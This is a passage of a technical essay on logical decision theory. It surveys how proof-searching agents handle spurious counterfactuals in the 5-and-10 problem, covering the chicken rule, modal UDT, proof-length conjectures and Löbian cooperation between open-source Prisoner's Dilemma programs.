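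Failures rose from two to five only because the worse action now has the higher number. In (0, 0), (5, 5) and (5, 10), the capped values tie, and the tie goes to the worse action. A designer who sees only the first payoffs on the lists can't tell whether the agent will choose well, because seven of the nine pairs work in one of these two worlds and fail in the other.

### Searching for the highest payoff first

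If the designer knows the actions and the possible payoffs, but not which action brings which payoff, the designer can put the highest possible payoff first on every list. The caps then have no effect, because the smaller of f(i) and u(i) is always u(i), and the agent takes an action with the best true payoff.

If there is no highest payoff, Benson-Tilsen begins each list with a formal symbol, ∞, that is ranked above every number. No action has a payoff of ∞, so the oracle returns yes for ∞ only if PA proves that the agent does not take that action. The agent would then take some action for which it had stored ∞, and PA would have proved something false about that action. Since PA is sound, this never happens, and the agent stores only true payoffs. The question about ∞ therefore serves the same purpose as the chicken rule, under which an agent immediately takes any action it proves it will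 not take.

A list that begins with an ordinary highest payoff is slightly weaker. In the usual problem, for example, the list might begin with the pair (10, 10). PA proves that the agent stores 10 for the ten and that it could not store a higher value for the five. PA therefore proves that the agent does not take the five, so the oracle says yes to "if the agent takes the five, the payoff is 10", and the agent stores 10 for both. The tie rule then makes it take the ten, which is the best choice, but the payoff it stored for the five is wrong.

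The paper's corollary states that beginning every list with ∞, or with the upper limit of the possible payoffs if there is one, is the *only* choice of first payoffs that guarantees the best action in every world. A later result extends the idea to other agents that use an oracle. For the agent with lists, the proof is short:

1. Suppose some list begins with less than the upper limit. Let i be the action whose first payoff all the others beat.
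2. Some possible payoff y is higher than f(i), and another action k might pay y. Then k dominates i, because y and f(k) both beat f(i).
3. The agent never takes i, however much i pays. If i pays more than y and the other actions pay no more than y, the agent misses the best payoff.

With payoffs of 0, 5 and 10, the corollary implies that (10, 10) is the only pair that never fails, but in the table (10, 5) never fails either.

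The table agrees with the definitions. With (10, 5), action 2 has a cap of 5. The cap matters only when action 2 pays 10, and action 2 then loses only if action 1 pays more than 5, which means it pays 10. In that case the agent takes action 1 and gets 10, and no action could have paid more. If action 1 pays 5 instead, both actions are worth 5 to the agent and the tie correctly goes to action 2. Action 2 does not dominate action 1, because its first payoff of 5 would have to be at least 10.

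The proof fails at step 3, which assumes that the payoff of i can be higher than y. The paper lets the true payoff of i grow without limit, but here y has to be 10, the highest possible payoff. If 7 were also a possible payoff, the corollary would be right about (10, 5). Action 1 could have a payoff of 7 and action 2 a payoff of 10, and the agent would value them at 7 and 5 and choose action 1.

The corollary therefore needs a proviso. It holds as stated if there is no highest possible payoff. If there is a highest and a second-highest, and at least two actions, exactly one other choice of first payoffs taken from the possible ones never fails. In that choice, the highest-numbered action's list begins with the second-highest payoff, and every other list begins with the highest. If the highest-numbered action's list began any lower, a mediocre rival could win. If any other list began below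 the highest payoff, a higher-numbered rival could win a tie with the second-highest payoff. That is why (5, 10), the mirror image of (10, 5), fails when action 1 pays 10 and action 2 pays 5.

The exception is too narrow to be very useful in practice, and it disappears as soon as a new payoff becomes possible between the top two. Searching for the highest payoff first is still the sensible rule, but the claim that it is the only rule is slightly too strong for a finite set of payoffs.

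### What the oracle and the transparent world leave out

The calculation needs the oracle to find every proof that exists and to report when none does. The agent moves past a payoff on its list only after learning that no proof of any length exists, whereas an ordinary program can rule out proofs only up to some length.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that search for proofs of at most k symbols in Peano arithmetic (PA), extended with two symbols for the actions "cooperate" and "defect". Such a search always ends. If it fails, the same formal system can prove that it failed, but that proof may be longer than k symbols.

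They demonstrate this with a program that looks for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it defects against a copy of itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof system would have proved something false. So the search fails and the program defects, which makes the statement it was trying to prove true. The proof system therefore can't always prove within k symbols what a program does after a failed search. If it could, the search would have found a proof that the program defects.

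Researchers only partly know how much longer the proof of a failure has to be. Duclaux and colleagues relate this to the length of the shortest proof that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. That proof needs at least n^ε symbols for some ε greater than 0, but nobody knows whether about n symbols would be enough.

For an agent with a limit on proof length, f(i) and u(i) may not be enough to determine the action. The argument for using only these two numbers converts a proof that the agent does not take i into a proof of the conditional about f(i). The second proof is at least slightly longer than the first, so it may not fit within the limit even if the first does. The Löbian arguments have the same difficulty, since each step adds length.

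Without an oracle, the agent may also have no list of questions to reorder. If it searches through proofs instead, the first conditional it finds for an action depends on how long the proofs are. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* lengthens a natural proof by adding a computation to the world program. That would change the agent's first conditional without changing any payoff, and this conditional would be harder to read off the agent's code than the first entry on a list.

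An oracle also makes the agent logically omniscient about PA, meaning it can learn whether any statement has a proof. Benson-Tilsen takes the corollary as "some small evidence" that agents like this can't avoid deliberately limiting what they know about themselves. He sees that as a reason to study agents that are uncertain about logic, which don't automatically have access to the consequences of their beliefs and which his calculation doesn't cover.

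Transparency excludes any world in which PA can't prove some action's payoff. On an infinite list, the agent's search for that payoff could go on forever. On a finite list, the search would end without storing a payoff for the action, and the agent would ignore the action even if it was the best one.

The earlier agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* gives up in a world where some payoffs have no proof. A commenter suggested that it could count any action without a provable positive payoff as worth 0. Slepnev agreed that this would work, but he was reluctant to call the resulting agent optimal in such a world. He added that such worlds often come from games where the players' positions are not symmetrical. In a game, an action's payoff depends on what the other player does, and if that player also decides by searching for proofs, PA may be unable to prove what they will do.

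## Which search rules protect the agent from a bad order?

A designer who knows which payoffs are possible can protect an agent by having it ask about the highest one first. Other repairs, which don't need a list of payoffs, change what the agent does before it compares payoffs or how long it keeps collecting proofs.

Most of these rules rely on a fact also used in the calculation from first payoffs: PA proves two different payoffs for an action only if it also proves that the agent does not take that action. So if PA proves both the natural conditional about an action and a spurious one, it also proves that the agent does not take the action. The agent can search for that proof and act on it.

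### The chicken rule

Nesov worked out the chicken rule in April 2011, and Slepnev built it into an agent with an oracle at the end of that year, in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. The agent has three steps:

1. If PA proves that the agent does not take some action a, take a at once.
2. Otherwise, find for each action a payoff u such that PA proves "if the agent takes this action, the payoff is u". If some action has no such payoff, give up.
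3. Take the action with the highest payoff found.

Slepnev uses two lemmas to show that, in Newcomb's problem, this agent takes only the closed box (action 1) rather than both boxes (action 2).

**Lemma 1.** PA proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 1,000,000, and that if it takes action 2, it gets 1,000. Both statements follow from the text of the world program, whatever the agent's code is.

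**Lemma 2.** PA proves no other payoff for either action. Suppose it proved that action 1 yields 42. By Lemma 1, it also proves that action 1 yields 1,000,000, so it proves that the agent does not take action 1. Step 1 then makes the agent take action 1, so PA has proved something false, which is impossible if PA is sound.

Each action therefore has exactly one payoff that the agent can find, and it finds that payoff regardless of the search order. The order of the checks in step 1 doesn't matter either, because none of them ever succeeds. The same argument works in any world where PA proves a payoff for every action, so the agent takes the best action there too.

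PA cannot prove Lemma 2, because if PA proved that it does not prove some statement, it would also prove its own consistency. PA also cannot prove that the agent takes the closed box. If it did, it would also prove that the agent does not take both boxes, and step 1 would then make the agent take both.

Benson-Tilsen dislikes the rule because the agent seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge. He also doubts that the rule would last, since an agent that can edit its own code might delete step 1, and nobody had shown whether it would. The rule is also hard to adapt to agents that assign probabilities to logical statements. The obvious version is to take any action that has probability 0, but in one such framework, by Paul Christiano, this may only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal.

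Nesov (2012) points out in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* that the sabotage only needs to make statements like "I take action 1" unprovable. Conditionals like "if I take action 1, the other player cooperates" can stay provable, and the agent uses these to choose.

*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* argues that the rule can also miss a contradiction. An agent might picture a number just before choosing it, and at no other time. From scans of its brain, we might prove that it will picture only a 5, without first proving anything about its choice. We could also prove that if it takes the ten, it pictures a 10. Assuming it takes the ten then leads to a contradiction, from which any payoff follows. According to the post, the chicken rule doesn't help, because nobody has proved that the agent will or won't take a particular bill.

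This objection fails for an agent with an oracle. If PA derives a contradiction from "the agent takes the ten", it proves that the agent does not take the ten. Step 1 checks whether any such proof exists, so reaching it through mental images makes no difference. The objection is stronger against a program with a limited search, which might find the conditional but miss the slightly longer proof that it rejects the action.

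### Playing chicken without an oracle

An ordinary program cannot determine in general whether a proof exists, but it only has to remain unpredictable until it has chosen. Nesov's version of the rule is for a program that lists proofs in order of length. In Newcomb's problem, we can write down proofs of the two natural conditionals. Let L be the length of the longer one. Before comparing payoffs, the program checks all proofs up to a length slightly above 2L. If one of them shows that the program will not take some action, the program takes that action.

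Suppose a spurious proof were no longer than L. Combining it with the natural proof for the same action would give a proof, at most a few steps longer than 2L, that the agent rejects the action. The program would find this proof and take the action, so PA would have proved a falsehood. Every spurious proof is therefore longer than L, and the program finds the natural ones first.

The designer has to know L before writing the program. A commenter, endoself, pointed out that the search limit is part of the agent's code, so raising it could lengthen the proofs about the agent and thereby increase L. Nesov replied that an upper bound on L would be enough. In Newcomb's problem, the natural proofs don't mention the agent's code, so raising the limit doesn't change L.

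Later in 2012, Slepnev published an algorithm that measures L for itself:

1. Search for conditionals of the form "if the agent takes a, the payoff is u", with no limit on length, until there is at least one for every action.
2. Let L be the length of the longest proof found. Search all proofs shorter than 10^L for one that the agent does not take some action a. If there is one, take a.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the highest payoff from step 1.

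Suppose that in the 5-and-10 problem this agent finds a spurious proof that the ten pays 0. The proof must state the conditional, which refers to the code of the world program, so L is probably larger than that code's length. The natural proof that the ten pays 10 is then far shorter than 10^L. Together, the two proofs give a similarly short proof that the agent does not take the ten. The agent finds this proof in step 2 and takes the ten. PA would then have proved a falsehood, so the agent never finds the spurious proof.

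This argument does not depend on the order in which step 1 goes through the proofs. Nesov describes the agent as taking the first argument it finds and then actively defending it against close competitors. This defence works because a spurious first proof would have a natural competitor close by.

A commenter asked whether the limit needed to grow so fast, and suggested L + 1. This would catch any spurious proof that first shows the agent rejecting the action and then derives the payoff from that, because the first part is shorter than the whole. Slepnev agreed that L + 1 should work in practice, but he had chosen a fast-growing limit mainly to make it easier to prove things about the agent. Nesov favored a wide margin for a different reason, which was that if one conditional has a proof of length L and its rival has one of length L + 10, the difference is too small to show that the first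 is the natural one.

The algorithm fails if spurious proofs are exponentially shorter than natural ones. Slepnev thought that somebody could probably construct a world where this happens, but he hadn't found one. His own trick of padding the better branch of the world program with a long computation might work. A few lines of code can run for an enormous number of steps, so a proof that follows the computation step by step could be longer than 10^L. One would still have to show that a short spurious proof exists.

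The protection also depends on how the world program is written, a limitation Slepnev accepted. Two programs that return the same payoffs can have natural proofs of very different lengths, and the agent may choose well in one and badly in the other. Step 1 never ends if some action has no provable payoff. Step 2 is impractical because even a proof of 100 symbols would make the agent search proofs of up to 10^100 symbols, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

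### Best outcomes first

The procedure that Soares and Fallenstein describe checks the best outcomes first, stops at the first proof, and has no chicken step. It wrongly evaluated the program that always outputs Low, but it does better when it evaluates itself.

Suppose PA proves that the agent does not take action a. Then PA also proves that a leads to the best outcome, because it proves every conditional that begins "if the agent takes a". The agent first looks for a proof that some action leads to the best outcome, so it takes either a or another action that has such a proof. It can't take a, because PA is sound. It therefore takes the other action and gets the best outcome, so the spurious proofs about a do no harm.

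Slepnev expressed this kind of agent in provability logic, which writes □S for "PA proves S", and the result goes by the name of modal UDT. *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains the translation. Take a world that pays 10 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 pays 10, and otherwise takes action 2. Write a for "the agent takes action 1" and u for "the payoff is 10". The two programs become two formulas:

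> a ↔ □(a → u)
>
> u ↔ a

Replacing u with a in the first formula gives a ↔ □(a → a). PA proves a → a, so a is true and the agent takes action 1. A theorem of provability logic guarantees that such formulas have exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence, as long as the agent's formula mentions actions and outcomes only inside a □. A mechanical procedure can also decide which formulas of this logic are provable. With finitely many actions and outcomes, an ordinary computer can therefore work out what the agent does, even though the agent has an oracle.

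A decision problem is provably extensional if PA proves that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. Fallenstein, Kenny Easwaran and Nate Soares proved that for every such problem there is a true statement φ such that modal UDT, searching for proofs in PA plus φ, gets the best outcome that any agent can get.

The statement φ lists the outcome of each action. Using φ, the agent can prove that the best action leads to the best achievable outcome, so its search goes no further than that outcome. The search can't end on a better outcome, because the agent would then take the corresponding action and, since PA plus φ is sound, get an outcome better than the best achievable one.

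The theorem is stronger than it looks. A theory that contains φ gives the agent the answers, but the 5-and-10 problem showed that an agent can have a proof of every relevant truth and still choose badly. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves a stronger version, in which modal UDT does at least as well as any rival decision theory expressed in the same logic, provided modal UDT's proof system can prove which action the rival takes and what the rival gets.

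A comment under that post shows that φ need not be tailor-made, because adding a sufficiently strong consistency statement is enough. The weakest such statement is that PA is consistent, the next is that PA does not prove its own inconsistency, and the series continues with ever stronger statements. For any given problem, some statement in the series settles everything the agent needs to know. According to the same discussion, Fallenstein checked the result for a version of modal UDT with an explicit chicken step, and it should hold there too.

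No single level of the series is enough for every problem. For any decision theory T there is an "evil" problem. Its world program works out what T does in that problem, then gives the second-best outcome to any agent that does the same and the best outcome to any agent that does something else. A forum user called drnickbone came up with the evil problem, and Fallenstein formulated it in provability logic. It is extensional, because the outcome depends only on the action. T gets the second-best outcome, while a trivial program that always takes the other action gets the best. Modal UDT with a stronger theory can beat T here, but it has an evil problem of its own.

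It is debatable whether this counts against T. One commenter called it a computational trick, since an agent has to think longer than T to do better, and T could match that agent if somebody told T what that agent decides. Fallenstein points out that if T had chosen another action, the world program would have predicted that action too, and T would still have received the second-best outcome. So T does worse than other agents, but could not have done better by acting differently.

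The theorem also needs a world that runs the agent and looks at what it does. It breaks down when the world rewards the agent for what PA can *prove* about it. Consider two such worlds:

- In the first, the outcome is good if PA proves that the agent takes action 1, and bad otherwise.
- In the second, the outcome is good if PA proves that the agent takes action 2, and bad otherwise.

Always taking action 1 wins in the first world, and always taking action 2 wins in the second. No agent whose choice depends only on answers about provability can win in both. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so the agent would get a yes to every question and take the same action in both worlds. This reasoning is simple enough to carry out in PA. So if PA proved that the agent takes action 1 in the first world and action 2 in the second, it would also prove that PA is consistent, which Gödel's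 second incompleteness theorem rules out.

A stronger predictor removes this obstacle. According to a comment under *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT*, if the two worlds use a theory much stronger than PA, an agent can win in both by doing one thing when its proof search succeeds and another when it fails. Other players who search for proofs are harder to handle, and modal UDT gives no general guarantee against them.

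Slepnev came to see modal UDT as a local peak. He wrote in 2018 that our world looks less like a modal formula than a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that change step by step according to local rules), and that decision theories would have to deal with such worlds.

### Collecting every proof before choosing

In the travel example, the order of the timetable did not affect the choice of a program that checked every journey first. *A simple approach to 5-and-10* applies the same idea to proofs. The agent looks for functions f that assign a payoff to each action and for which PA proves that the agent's payoff is f of the action it takes. An agent that stops at the first such f may stop at one that assigns 5 to taking the five and 0 to taking the ten. The post's agent finds every provable f, scores each action by the highest payoff that any of them assigns to it, and takes the action with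 the highest score.

The true f is among the functions the agent finds, so the agent assigns the best action at least its real payoff. It could choose a worse action only if some provable f assigned that action at least as much. The agent would then receive less than that f assigned, which would make that f false. A sound theory does not prove false statements, so the agent takes the best action. The order in which it finds the functions can't affect its choice, because it chooses only after finding them all.

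Modal UDT also has a version that collects first. The code in *From halting oracles to modal logic* queries the oracle about every action-outcome pair, keeps the pairs for which the answer is yes, and takes the action from the pair with the best outcome. If both versions break ties the same way and share a default action, this agent takes the same action as the best-first agent. So for an agent with an oracle and a finite list of outcomes, the best-first order only reduces the number of queries. The agent is protected because it would choose any provable better outcome over the one it settles for.

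Without an oracle, an agent that looks for every f never finishes, because there are infinitely many proofs to check. Slepnev raised this difficulty in reply to the 2018 post. If the agent stops at the first f, the old problem returns, and he wrote that nobody knows whether stopping at some maximum proof length would avoid it.

One safe rule is to collect all conditionals with proofs up to a certain length and then take the action with the highest proven payoff, as Slepnev's original agent did in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. This rule protects the agent if the limit is high enough to include the natural proof for the best action. The conditional the agent acts on then gives a payoff at least as high as the best action's, and because the proof system is sound, the agent receives that payoff. Spurious proofs about the other actions make no difference, however many there are.

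The agent's behavior is unknown when the limit is too low for it to find that natural proof. It may find only a spurious conditional about the best action. A designer who can read a short world program can estimate how long the natural proof is, but an agent in an unfamiliar world has no such estimate, and the padded world program shows that the proof can be much longer than one would expect from the problem. Slepnev's 10^L algorithm was meant to let the agent find a limit by itself, but it relies on the first proofs the agent finds not being exponentially shorter than the natural ones.

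### Must an optimal agent play chicken?

Best-first search and complete collection have no explicit chicken step, but according to a theorem that Benson-Tilsen posted in November 2014, this unattractive rule is unavoidable in worlds with no highest possible payoff. The theorem covers any agent that learns about its world only by asking an oracle which conditionals are provable, a much broader class than the agents with lists in his earlier paper.

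In a transparent world, if PA proves that the agent rejects an action, the oracle answers yes to every payoff for that action. Otherwise, it answers yes only to the true payoff. The theorem assumes a *halting agent*, which chooses an action for every combination of these two answer patterns across actions, including combinations that never occur.

Benson-Tilsen shows how to calculate such an agent's action. The calculation starts by assuming that the oracle says yes to everything and finding which action the agent would take. It then changes the answers about that action so that only its true payoff gets a yes, and finds which action the agent would take now. It repeats this correction for each new action until one comes up for the second time, and that is the action the agent really takes.

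The table shows how this applies to two agents in the 5-and-10 problem. One has lists that begin with 5 for taking the five and 0 for taking the ten. The other follows the chicken rule and checks the five first.

| Payoffs for the five that get a yes | Payoffs for the ten that get a yes | Agent with lists | Agent with the chicken rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | all | five | five |
| only 5 | all | five | ten |
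| only 5 | only 10 | ten | ten |

The agent with lists takes the five again in the second row. It takes the five in both rows where the oracle answers yes to every question about the ten, so PA can prove by Löb's theorem that the agent rejects the ten. The chicken-rule agent takes the ten in the second row, so the calculation continues to the third row, where the agent takes the ten again.

The agent with lists finished its calculation before using the true payoff of taking the ten, so the result would be the same if the ten were worth a million. An agent that is optimal in every simple world must therefore avoid repeating itself until the true payoffs of all its actions have affected the calculation. At each stage before that, it has to follow the chicken rule, which is to take an action for which the oracle answers yes to every question.

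The order of the checks can vary somewhat under the theorem. The agent must check the same action first in every world, but its second check may depend on the payoff of the first action, its third on the payoffs of the first two, and so on. The payoff of an unchecked action cannot influence the order, because the oracle still answers yes to every question about that action, which hides its true payoff. This variation doesn't affect the final choice, since none of the checks succeeds in reality.

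If there is a highest payoff, a best-first agent implicitly plays chicken, because it would take any action it could prove it won't take. It fails to do so only when another action already brings the highest payoff, so not playing chicken doesn't lower its payoff.

The theorem weakens the complaint about sabotage, at least as a reason to prefer another agent with an oracle, because any such agent without the rule does badly in some simple world. It also gives an agent a reason not to delete the rule from its code, since doing so could lose it money, but it doesn't prove that the agent would recognize this risk. The theorem leaves one loophole, because Benson-Tilsen could not rule out an agent that runs forever on some impossible combination of answers and is still optimal in every simple world. The theorem also doesn't cover worlds that contain other agents with oracles, since these worlds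 are often not transparent.

### Is the shortest proof the genuine one?

All these rules stop spurious conditionals from doing damage, but an agent can't use them to tell which conditionals are spurious. If natural conditionals always had shorter proofs than spurious ones, an agent could list proofs by length and trust the first one about each action.

A commenter on Slepnev's 2011 post suggested something close to this, in which a conditional would count as silly if its shortest proof works by refuting its premise. Slepnev answered that he could lead such a criterion into Löbian traps by tweaking the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. Garrabrant later made an informal conjecture that a much shorter proof marks a genuine consequence. The researchers at the MIRI workshop where he proposed it expected it to be false, but for a while they couldn't find a counterexample, and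 they began to call it the "Trolljecture".

The agent in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* takes action 1 only if PA proves that action 1 yields 10, but PA proves that it yields 0. PA has no proof of the intuitively correct conditional for this agent, so the post limits the agent's search to proofs of at most n symbols in order to compare the lengths of two proofs.

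The argument that action 1 yields 0 still works, and its proof length grows only as fast as log n, roughly the number of digits in n. Any proof that action 1 yields 10 must be longer than n symbols. If there were a shorter one, the agent would find it and take action 1, and PA would have proved two different payoffs for an action the agent takes. A longer proof does exist, because PA can trace the agent's whole search, prove that it ends with action 2, and from that derive any claim about what action 1 yields. By raising n, we can make the proof of the right conditional longer than the proof of the wrong one by any factor.

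An agent that trusted the shortest proof would therefore be wrong about action 1. The post compares what is missing to intervention in a causal diagram, where we set a variable by hand and cut its links to its causes. Cutting the link between the agent's action and the proof search behind it would block the inference that makes action 1 look worthless, but nobody had a good way to make that cut in logic.

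*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to fix the idea by choosing the starting assumptions more carefully. It adds "PA is consistent" to the axioms, along with the false premise that the agent takes action 1, and then compares how long it takes to derive each payoff. The proof of 10 is now the short one, because 10 follows directly from the text of the world program, while deriving 0 requires Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The criterion also fits the way mathematicians can reason sensibly about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, since reaching a contradiction would take a very long proof. But according to an update at the top of the post, this version fails too, on another counterexample.

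### What the chicken rule does to rejected actions

Fallenstein found that the chicken rule can mislead the agent about the consequences of an action it rejects. PA proves a conditional exactly when it holds in every model of PA, meaning every structure that satisfies the axioms. The ordinary natural numbers are one model, but there are also nonstandard models, some of which contain extra objects that count as proofs of false statements within the model. When the agent evaluates an action it will not take, its conclusions in effect depend on what happens in the nonstandard models where it does take that action.

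The chicken rule guarantees that such models exist for every action. But in general, the agent takes the rejected action in those models only because "PA proves that the agent rejects this action" holds there, which triggers the chicken rule. So the agent evaluates the action under an odd extra assumption, and its evaluation can be wrong if the world is sensitive to that assumption.

Fallenstein's example is a variant of the 5-and-10 problem. Action 2 yields 5. Action 1 yields 10, unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it yields 0. An agent that takes action 1 always gets 10, because PA is sound and so cannot prove that the agent doesn't take it. Modal UDT nevertheless takes action 2 and gets 5.

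The reason is that PA proves the following statement, which we can call T: "if the agent takes action 1, then it is provable that the agent does not take action 1". Modal UDT has no explicit chicken step, so the proof uses Löb's theorem:

1. Suppose T is provable. Then PA proves that action 1 pays 0.
2. PA also proves that action 2 pays 5, so the agent's search ends there at the latest. The agent takes action 1 only if it first finds a proof that action 1 pays 10 or 5.
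3. If it does find one, PA has proved two different payoffs for action 1, and therefore proves that the agent does not take it. So T is true.
4. PA can carry out steps 1 to 3, so by Löb's theorem it proves T.

The agent therefore believes that action 1 pays 0. This is consistent with the optimality theorem, which covers worlds where the outcome depends only on the agent's action. In this world, the outcome also depends on what PA proves about the agent. The argument is specific to PA, so applying it to a modal UDT agent with a stronger theory requires a version of the problem written for that theory.

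Fallenstein thinks this failure is worse than an evil problem because the agent has no way to notice it. In some worlds PA cannot determine an action's payoff, and this gap is a warning that the agent may choose badly. Here, though, PA proves exactly one payoff for each action, and the agent takes the action with the higher payoff.

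## What happens when two agents search in different orders?

When an agent that follows the chicken rule acts alone, the order in which it checks its actions doesn't matter, because none of the checks ever succeeds. One commenter under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* asked what the agent would do if the proof system proved that it takes neither of its two actions. The reply was that it would take whichever one it checked first, but that the order doesn't matter because this happens only if the system is unsound. In March 2013, a LessWrong user called Karl, who had also expected the order not to matter, showed that it does when two such agents play each other.

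Karl's game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In Karl's version, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

Both players use Slepnev's chicken-rule agent with an oracle, which gives up if some action has no provable payoff. The players differ only in the order of their first checks:

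- The D-first agent looks for a proof that it will not defect, and then for a proof that it will not cooperate.
- The C-first agent looks for the same two proofs about itself in the opposite order.

Each agent cooperates with an exact copy of itself. Both players run the same program, so PA proves that they act alike, and the agent only has to compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection. But when the D-first agent plays the C-first agent, the D-first agent gives up and the C-first agent does not cooperate.

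### A model in which every check succeeds

Karl's argument uses a nonstandard model of PA, which has extra numbers larger than every ordinary number. Since PA cannot prove its own consistency, the statement "PA is inconsistent" is true in some of these models. In those models, one of the extra numbers counts as coding a proof of a contradiction, although it codes no finite proof that anyone could write down. Every statement is therefore "provable" there.

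PA proves only what is true in every model, so it cannot prove a statement that is false in this one. The argument then runs as follows:

1. In the model, each agent's first check succeeds. The D-first agent "proves" that it will not defect, so it defects. The C-first agent "proves" that it will not cooperate, so it cooperates.
2. The D-first agent therefore gets 5 in the model and the C-first agent gets 0. So PA cannot prove that defecting brings the D-first agent anything except 5, or that cooperating brings the C-first agent anything except 0.
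3. In reality, PA is sound and no check succeeds. The best payoff the C-first agent can find for cooperating is 0, which is less than defecting would pay, so it does not cooperate.
4. Suppose the D-first agent found a payoff for both actions. Its payoff for defecting would be 5, the highest in the game, so it would defect. The proof that defecting pays 5 would then require the C-first agent to cooperate, which step 3 rules out. The D-first agent therefore has no provable payoff for at least one action, and gives up.

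In this model, two D-first agents both defect, and two C-first agents both cooperate. This is consistent with the theorem that copies act alike, and the copies can still find the payoffs they need.

This effect is self-fulfilling, because changing the order of the checks changes what PA can prove about the two players. It is unusual because the order makes a difference only in a situation that never occurs. PA cannot rule that situation out, so the agents no longer have the proofs they need.

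### How different can the two orders be?

Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, wondered whether the chicken rule could be avoided. He suggested a stronger oracle that goes through all theorems of the form "if the agent takes a, the payoff is at least u" and returns the action with the highest u, or an error if there is no highest u. Karl replied that this agent fails because of Löb's theorem. If PA proves that the agent returns an error, it also proves every statement of that form, because the agent takes no action. There is then no highest u, so the agent returns an error. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that the agent returns an error.

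Dai then considered an agent that scans all the theorems of PA and takes an action as soon as it finds a theorem that it won't take that action. Dai asked whether two of these agents would also fail if they scanned the theorems in different orders.

Karl answered that it depends on how different the orders are. The agents should be safe in the Prisoner's Dilemma if PA proves that, when there are such theorems about both agents, the first one each agent finds is about the same action. Otherwise, there is a model of PA in which the agents take different actions, and the original problem returns. The condition involves both search orders, so a designer who controls only one agent cannot guarantee it.

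Slepnev replied that he had claimed his result only for identical agents. He asked whether an agent should cooperate with a slightly modified version of itself if it can't prove that the other won't take advantage of it. He wrote that designers could define families of agents that all cooperate with one another, but that updateless decision theory looks for exact logical copies of the agent. He thought games between different agents probably need a new idea.

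That defence is fair, because Karl's example does not contradict the theorem. But the example shows how narrow the theorem is, since it no longer applies when two agents differ only in the order of two checks that never succeed. In the discussion of the original post, one participant had already called games between different algorithms moderately difficult, and said that the known solutions for programs without an oracle worked only because they favoured one outcome in advance.

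### Programs that search for one statement

A program can favour an outcome by searching for only one statement. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a program that reads its opponent's source code and defects unless it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates with it. The proof can be at most k characters long, where k is the program's budget. They call the program DUPOC, and Duclaux and colleagues call it DupocBot. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, attributes the idea to unpublished work by Slepnev.

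Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if k is large enough, even though each one cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, about 95% predicted that the searches would run out and both programs would defect.

The reason is a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, published by Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k. In the form that DupocBot needs, the theorem is:

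> Suppose PA proves, for all k above some threshold, "if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k)". Then for all k above some threshold, p(k) has a proof of at most k characters.

The two thresholds may differ, and the theorem assumes a version of PA that can write numbers compactly. Now let p(k) be "DupocBot with budget k cooperates with its copy":

1. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, DupocBot finds it and cooperates, so p(k) is true.
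2. This reasoning uses only the program's code and works for every k, so PA can prove it for all k at once.
3. By the theorem, p(k) has a proof within the budget when k is large enough. Both programs find a proof and cooperate.

The ordinary Löb's theorem would give a proof of p(k) without limiting its length. The bounded version works because most of the argument is the same for every k. Writing down a particular k takes only about log k digits, and the proofs used in the argument grow no faster than a power of log k. The length limit grows much faster, so the proof fits within it once k is large enough. The argument also avoids an endless chain of one program proving that the other proves something, because it uses a sentence that refers to itself, as Löb's original proof does.

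Search order doesn't affect this result. The programs of Critch and colleagues try strings in alphabetical order, but the proof of the bounded theorem doesn't rely on that order. If both programs tried the proof of their own cooperation first, they would stop almost at once and still cooperate. Benson-Tilsen's derivation of the 5-and-10 problem did depend on order, because PA had to prove which conditional the agent would find first. DupocBot responds to only one statement, so any search that covers all proofs up to the limit leads to the same action.

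The same difference explains why Karl's agents fail. Oesterheld notes that if PA were inconsistent, an idealised DupocBot with no length limit would always cooperate, because its one search would succeed. Karl's agents can respond to either of two proofs, so in the inconsistent model their actions depend on which proof they look for first.

The two programs can also cooperate without being copies of each other. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that an older program, CliqueBot, cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own, so adding a comment to one CliqueBot's code is enough to make both defect. Other programs cooperate whenever they find a short enough proof that their opponent does. Critch proves that any two such programs cooperate if their proof-length budgets are large enough and increase sufficiently with the length of the opponent's code.

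Oesterheld shows that several programs built on different principles also cooperate with one another. Besides DupocBot, they include:

- CIMCIC, which cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates";
- PrudentBot, which requires a proof that its opponent cooperates with it and another that the opponent defects, at least with high probability, against a program that always defects;
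- a program that cooperates with a small fixed probability and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result.

The designer's choice of target still determines the outcome, even though the order of the search does not. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. It seems friendlier than DupocBot, and it never defects against a cooperator. But when two CupodBots meet, "both defect" is the statement that becomes true if the programs prove it, so the bounded theorem implies that they defect when k is large.

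### DupocBot against CupodBot

The outcome is less obvious when DupocBot plays CupodBot. DupocBot needs a proof that CupodBot cooperates, but CupodBot cooperates only if its own search fails.

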